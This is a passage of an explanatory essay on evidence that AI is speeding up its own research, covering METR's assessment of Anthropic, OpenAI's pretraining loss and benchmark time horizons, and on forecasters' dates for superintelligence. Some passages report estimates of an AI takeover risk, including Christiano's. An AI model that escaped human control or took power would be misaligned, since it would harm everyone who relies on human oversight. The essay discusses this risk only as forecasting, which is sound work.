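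Any such index depends on assumptions, because no single test suits both old and new models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains one way to build an index, using mathematics tests. The method gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then finds the values that best predict which questions each model gets right. In the simplest case:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

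A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Once new models answer nearly all the old questions correctly, those questions can't show how much better the models have become. The score then depends on harder questions and on how much harder the index rates them. If it places the hard questions further apart in difficulty, the newest models appear to have gained more.

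When METR changed its assumption about the spread of difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for this uncertainty or for the choice of which models to include, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's judgement that progress has doubled therefore depends a good deal on its other evidence.

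Models that the public has never used account for part of the result. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The unreleased models also suggest that the acceleration was more than a single jump at Claude Mythos, a big advance in spring 2026. After a single jump, improvement should have returned to its old rate, but it stayed faster. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The lasting acceleration would then be real, but smaller than 1.9 times.

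The index also favours tasks that a computer can mark. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, and it is unsure how far the gains extend to less clearly defined work. Naam considers such work far more typical of what people do inside AI companies. But METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration, since it also found that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

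### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective and very uncertain estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

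The 80% applies only to the increase in the rate, which is 0.9 if progress is 1.9 times as fast:

rate of progress with AI's contribution alone = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old rate

Other causes would account for the remaining 0.18. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3, for which the same calculation would give 1.2 or 2.6, respectively.

Progress that is 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. Redwood Research describes a lab as having a fourfold labour uplift from AI if the lab would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have every employee do four hours' work in each hour. The lab's models still wouldn't improve four times as fast, because it would have no more computers for training or experiments.

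To see how large the difference could be, suppose that 60% of past progress came from growth in computing power and 40% from better methods. Suppose also that four times as much labour only doubles the rate at which researchers improve their methods, because experiments need computers too. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate:

rate of progress = 0.6 + 0.4 × (labour uplift)^0.5

| Labour uplift | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
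|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2.5x, Kwa's estimate for the second quarter | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 7.8x | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12x, the October staff polls | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |

On these assumptions, AI would have to make Anthropic's staff nearly eight times as productive to raise overall progress 1.7-fold. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 times would be far too small for that. The twelvefold gain that staff claimed in polls would be consistent with a doubling of progress. METR also reads the polls this way, though it gives them little weight.

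Kwa's figure covers only coding agents and is for the spring, so AI's help may have grown a lot by October. Labour may also matter more than the formula assumes. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the required uplift to a little over four. But that is still well above Kwa's estimate, so anyone who accepts that estimate should suspect that METR's 80% is too high.

### Other explanations

AI progress has accelerated before, when agents were too weak to have caused it. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the older data and checked which best predicted the scores of later models.

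The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't trained them for. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

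nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, uses this history to challenge METR's conclusion. The earlier acceleration, which began in 2024 with reasoning models, was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. If agents had added a second doubling to the first, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

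This explanation fits the timing well, and METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with METR's 80% figure for October 2026. If reasoning training doubled Anthropic's pace and the pace has stayed about the same since, AI could be responsible for most of the acceleration now only if the effect of reasoning training faded while AI's grew. That is possible, since new methods often give their largest gains early, but the two changes would have to roughly cancel out, which would be a coincidence. They would not have to match so closely if progress had accelerated again in recent months, and METR reports signs that some growth rates have risen further.

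Labs can also speed up research by spending more, without AI doing any of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole trend. But a lab can also spend more on experiments, data and people. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If causes like these were responsible for half of the acceleration instead of a fifth, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to 1.45 times the old rate.

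METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a recovery from that period.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

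Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's work but found the size of the effect hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions, which he accepted make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks that concern METR.

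The argument is reasonable, since a method that doubles one lab's pace could presumably help its rivals too. But Anthropic's earlier statements show why outsiders want to see the evidence. According to Brinsa, the company said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. An unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

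The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower one. METR said that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

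### OpenAI's pretraining record

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the acceleration isn't unique to Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −ln(the probability that the model gave to the correct token)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' loss on data kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The newest models score below 0.8. If these losses use natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token has risen from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. OpenAI associates the latest of these seemingly small gains with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

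Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed until GPT-5.2 almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through training after pretraining.

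In 2024, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for the change, they may understate the progress made around then. That would make the old trend look too flat, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits its test set is small.

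According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration of AI development mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more detailed explanation that doesn't need AI at all. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, then trained larger models in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from that time in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat.

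OpenAI's record is therefore much stronger evidence that AI progress sped up in 2026 than that AI caused the speedup. It also shows that late adoption of reasoning training can't fully explain the speedup, because OpenAI adopted it early and pretraining loss measures a model before reasoning training begins.

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a lab could make its models much more capable without any change in their loss.

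### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but such a steep rise probably reflects a real change.

A 26% share is too small to account for METR's result. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share also measures the amount of work, and many routine projects may improve a model less than one good idea. If METR's estimate is right, most of AI's effect must come from helping people with research they still lead.

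Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI is therefore speeding up its own development with people still involved, and how much faster that development can go depends partly on how soon AI acquires their judgement.

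Outsiders could follow that change better if labs published more than benchmark scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers. But it would also rise if a lab just bought more chips, so it would be most useful alongside a record of which discoveries AI made without help.

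## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

The forecasters who have studied this question most closely changed their dates substantially in 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project judged that a superhuman AI researcher, able to do all of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. One of its members had previously expected it around 2030. Other people's estimates range from a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year to even odds of a weaker milestone by 2034. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's fast progress on tasks that a computer can grade will extend to work that needs judgement.

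### The AI Futures Project's dates

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to program without human help and reaches superintelligence in 2027. This was never the group's median forecast. In December 2025 the group pushed back its dates. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. In February 2026 the group found that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

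| Published | Automated coder (medians) | More powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* scenario | 2027 | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Lifland: mid-2032 | Superintelligence around 2034 |
| January–February 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | AGI between 2029 and 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | AGI about 18 months sooner than before |
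| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Not the focus of the update | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |

The April change had two main causes. New models had done well on METR's coding benchmark, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the AI score's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate only on benchmark tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner.

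In August the three forecasters disagreed more about the latest likely date for an automated coder than about the earliest. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of one by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, whereas Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Lifland allowed much more for the possibility that some obstacle delays AI for decades.

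The November change came mostly from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after events had lagged behind it for more than a year. Their own model had made this look very unlikely in August, when even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November below 4%.

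When a measurement contradicts a model that badly, either one could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. For someone who starts at 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real becomes:

0.04 × 0.7 ÷ (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 13%

Someone who starts at 30% ends up at 60%. So to accept the November forecast, a reader has to conclude both that the August model was badly wrong and that METR was roughly right. The group thinks its model was wrong, but it looked for the error and reached no strong conclusions.

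There is also some evidence against a general doubling. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one. OpenAI could be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, but in that case the forecast describes the fastest company rather than the industry.

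### Two ways to calculate a date

For the automated coder, the group's favourite method in August was to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

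Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the uplift in excess of 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also considered other evidence, including time horizons and the labs' revenue.

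The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Lifland and colleagues derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of eight months would push it back to mid-2029. The starting point matters less, since starting from an uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 adds only one doubling, or five months. The doubling time is hard to measure because staff overestimate their gains, and may do so more as agents improve.

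The November update uses several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. One uses the group's full model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions, such as how quickly AI acquires research taste. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of about 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this meant AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that met the first condition.

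Filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but it can't show that the model is sound. Under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, fewer than one simulation in 25 would have reached 1.7 by November, so the filtered result rests on a small and atypical share of the simulations. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because most of them start from data about Anthropic and several use the same METR estimate.

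All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so they differ from predictions of what will happen. The group itself is calling for a pause. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a serious slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so a reader could accept the group's whole analysis and still think a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

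### Probabilities from other forecasters

Paul Christiano is among the most alarmed of the well-known forecasters. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind modern chatbots, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks for himself. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. Patel said Christiano saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

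| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

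The first three estimates are closer than they look. Christiano's one in three is about as bold as the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, because his event is harder to achieve and his deadline is slightly earlier. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. The three estimates are not independent, because the forecasters belong to a small community and were all reacting to the same few weeks of news. Mother Jones found that even most people in that community think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

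Christiano has also described the risk of an AI takeover in terms that are easy to confuse with a date for superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in a Toronto lecture he spoke of a "high risk" of a takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. A takeover requires AI that is both powerful enough and out of control, so it must be less likely than AI that is merely powerful enough. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

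Alexander gave his forecast before METR's Anthropic assessment and may have changed it since. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argued that AI is already clever enough for most office work but gets confused and lacks awareness of its situation. He argued that benchmarks show it improving fast enough to overcome these problems around the early end of his range. He thought progress could take longer if computing power runs short around 2028, or if AI's more obvious faults are masking some other way in which it is unsuited to real jobs. He called recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens when research talent is plentiful but computing power is scarce.

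Alexander also gives separate forecasts for when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it will actually do half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the second date comes less than ten years after the first. By his median estimates, AI could be capable of 90% of these jobs in 2034 and still be doing fewer than half of them in the early 2040s. The same delay would apply to software jobs, though programmers have adopted AI faster than most professions.

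Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates, but the best-known one is out of date. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2023, before coding agents existed. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW in November 2026 that the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10%. That figure has no date attached, so it is little help in predicting when superintelligence might arrive.

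### How METR measures time horizon

Many forecasts of powerful AI draw on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The AI usually works several times faster on tasks it completes, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it runs unattended for two hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve has this form:

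chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

For a task as long as the time horizon, this gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6, which would give the model roughly a 70% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 20-hour one.

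These chances are averages over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the model always completed could rely on it for those.

The early figures in the table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update.

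| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | About 16 hours, the most METR could then measure reliably |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 update | About a working week |

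From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. Measured on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

### What the benchmark leaves out

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of METR's hardest tasks, which made the limit of their abilities difficult to measure. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours, a span of nearly four doublings. Its January set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

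The growth rate is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the growth rate too.

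Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4 and o1 mostly advanced through the easier range. Later models' time horizons kept growing quickly in the harder range, so AI's underlying ability may have accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

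A more basic limitation is that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer has to be able to score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: the AI never has to coordinate with anyone, seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

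The people METR times are also new to the task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project well would. An eight-hour task in METR's set may therefore take only an hour or two for the employee whose job AI would take over.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that the benchmark is badly misleading about AI research, the work that matters most for superintelligence. OpenAI and Google have released data on how often AI succeeds at internal tasks of different lengths. Naam estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

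OpenAI's own figure is lower than 16 minutes. Naam raised it to 16 because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible requests, and because its tools sometimes fail. Impossible tasks can lower a measured time horizon a lot. If one in ten of the tasks given to Opus 4.5 had been impossible, the curve above would have put its 80% time horizon at about eight minutes instead of 27. Naam's correction favours AI, which makes his conclusion harder to dismiss, but a modest error in the assumed number of impossible tasks could change the 16 minutes considerably. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

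Benchmark scores would predict 80% time horizons of about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on real tasks there. If the real-task horizons double every four months, as the benchmark horizon roughly does, the horizon at OpenAI will reach nine hours after about five doublings, or 20 months, around July 2028, and the horizon at Google will reach six hours in about 21 months.

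Part of the gap probably comes from different ways of timing people. Naam says METR's timings could be up to ten times longer than an expert in the field would need. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI, which is less than two doublings, or a delay of about seven months. As he says, this can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of the delay.

Naam says real task length is growing more slowly than the benchmark. He finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the gap between real task length and the benchmark widens every month. The table assumes that the benchmark keeps doubling every four months.

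| Doubling time of real tasks | Wait until AI handles nine-hour tasks at OpenAI | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 33-fold |
| 8 months | 3 years 4 months | About 90-fold |
| 12 months | 5 years | About 130-fold |

The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap, because a fixed gap need not delay a forecast. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement for an automated coder is in METR's units. With a constant 33-fold gap, a working year of 2,000 hours on the benchmark corresponds to about 60 hours of real work at OpenAI. A forecaster who thinks AI could automate coding once it reliably handles 60-hour tasks has already allowed for the gap. Going from nine hours to a year on the benchmark takes almost eight doublings, or about 28 months at the latest rate, which gives early 2029, close to Halstead's August median. Kokotajlo's earlier date requires something to speed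 up, such as the doublings.

If real task length instead takes eight months to double, getting from 16 minutes to 60 hours would take more than five years, and the automated coder would not arrive until 2032. Naam's claim about growth could therefore invalidate the early forecasts, but it is based on much less data than his claim about the gap. Four months is only long enough for about one doubling on the benchmark, and OpenAI changed its method during the autumn. As AI improves, staff may also give it more awkward jobs of any given length, which would hold down the measured success rate.

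Fithian's result is some reason to expect faster growth. Both companies' figures are between two and 30 minutes, where a small improvement in AI greatly increases METR's time horizon. If real tasks behave the same way, the companies' figures should pass 30 minutes quickly. If they are still below 30 minutes in late 2027, that would be strong evidence for Naam's view.

### Tests of judgement and the proofs of autumn 2026

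In its latest update, METR tried to measure some of what its older tasks leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the same update, the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers.

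These results fit Hong's finding that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. But a model can fall short of that demanding standard on every task and still save the employee most of the work.

Mathematics is the best evidence that such weaknesses may not last. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Any sensible estimate of the human working time for that problem would be far longer than a week. Finding a proof also takes something like research taste, because a mathematician has to choose which of many approaches to pursue.

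Christiano thinks the October surge in AI mathematics surpassed the previous decade's advances, and he sees it as a warning about what could happen next in machine learning. He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has mathematics, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but the labs are also putting far more money and effort into automating it.

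The comparison is only partly convincing. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a computer can quickly reject the bad attempts. Some AI research is similar. If the goal is to train a small model faster, researchers can simply time the training. But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a lab can't afford thousands of full training runs to find out. There is no automatic check for whether an evaluation is useful, and models did badly at designing useful ones. The results in mathematics therefore make it more likely that AI will soon do the measurable parts of AI research extremely well, but they don't show how much of the research is measurable.

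The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, doubts that success at coding leads to general intelligence. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he argued that much of the recent advance came from combining models with conventional tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, which probably help most with work like coding. He saw no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence. The autumn's proofs don't refute his argument, since a proof checker is one of these tools. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with the alarmed forecasters about the dangers of AI. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, and has called the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown, but neither view rules out superintelligence arriving soon.

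Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His objection bears more on how useful AI is today than on how fast it is improving, because METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%. But reliability matters more as projects get longer. An AI with an 80% chance of getting each step right will complete ten steps without a mistake only 11% of the time, unless it can find and fix its own mistakes. Automatic checks reveal mistakes within minutes in mathematics and much of coding, but in research that takes months to show whether an idea was good, an AI would have to notice the mistakes itself.

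## Why do informed insiders disagree?

The argument about developers' jobs is partly a misunderstanding, because people who seem to disagree are often describing different events. Disagreement about superintelligence is harder to explain, since forecasters who use the same definition and don't sell AI still give dates decades apart.

### Different questions

Surveys suggest that executives expect AI to take over a lot of work without reducing employment much, as they should if they distinguish tasks from jobs. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people, 65% of managers and leaders thought AI agents could do at least half of their job within three years. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* (2026) reports that American executives in another survey expected AI to cut their companies' employment by only 1.2% over three years, which would mean 12 fewer employees at a company of 1,000.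 The two surveys covered different people, but their results are compatible because work can change a lot even if employment barely falls.

The same distinction narrows the disagreement between Amodei and his critics Narayanan and Kapoor. They agree that AI can write most of a company's code without reducing its need for engineers, but disagree about how long people will keep doing the rest of the job.

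Some disagreement about jobs remains even when people answer the same question. American employees generally expect AI to create jobs, whereas their employers expect a small cut. People who doubt that powerful AI is close can still be pessimistic about jobs for beginners. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expects recent starters' share of hiring at 15 top technology companies to stay near its current low.

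The panel is also a good test of whether differing definitions explain the disagreement about superintelligence, because all its members answer the same question. They define AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

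So even when they share a definition, the typical expert and the most alarmed forecasters differ by about 30 years. The experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts with median dates of 2040 and 2060 may therefore each think the other's date is quite possible.

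The wording of the AGI question could account for a few of those years, since someone might expect AGI in 2045 but think the panel will argue about it until 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier question with a similar framing, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Prototypes and finished products

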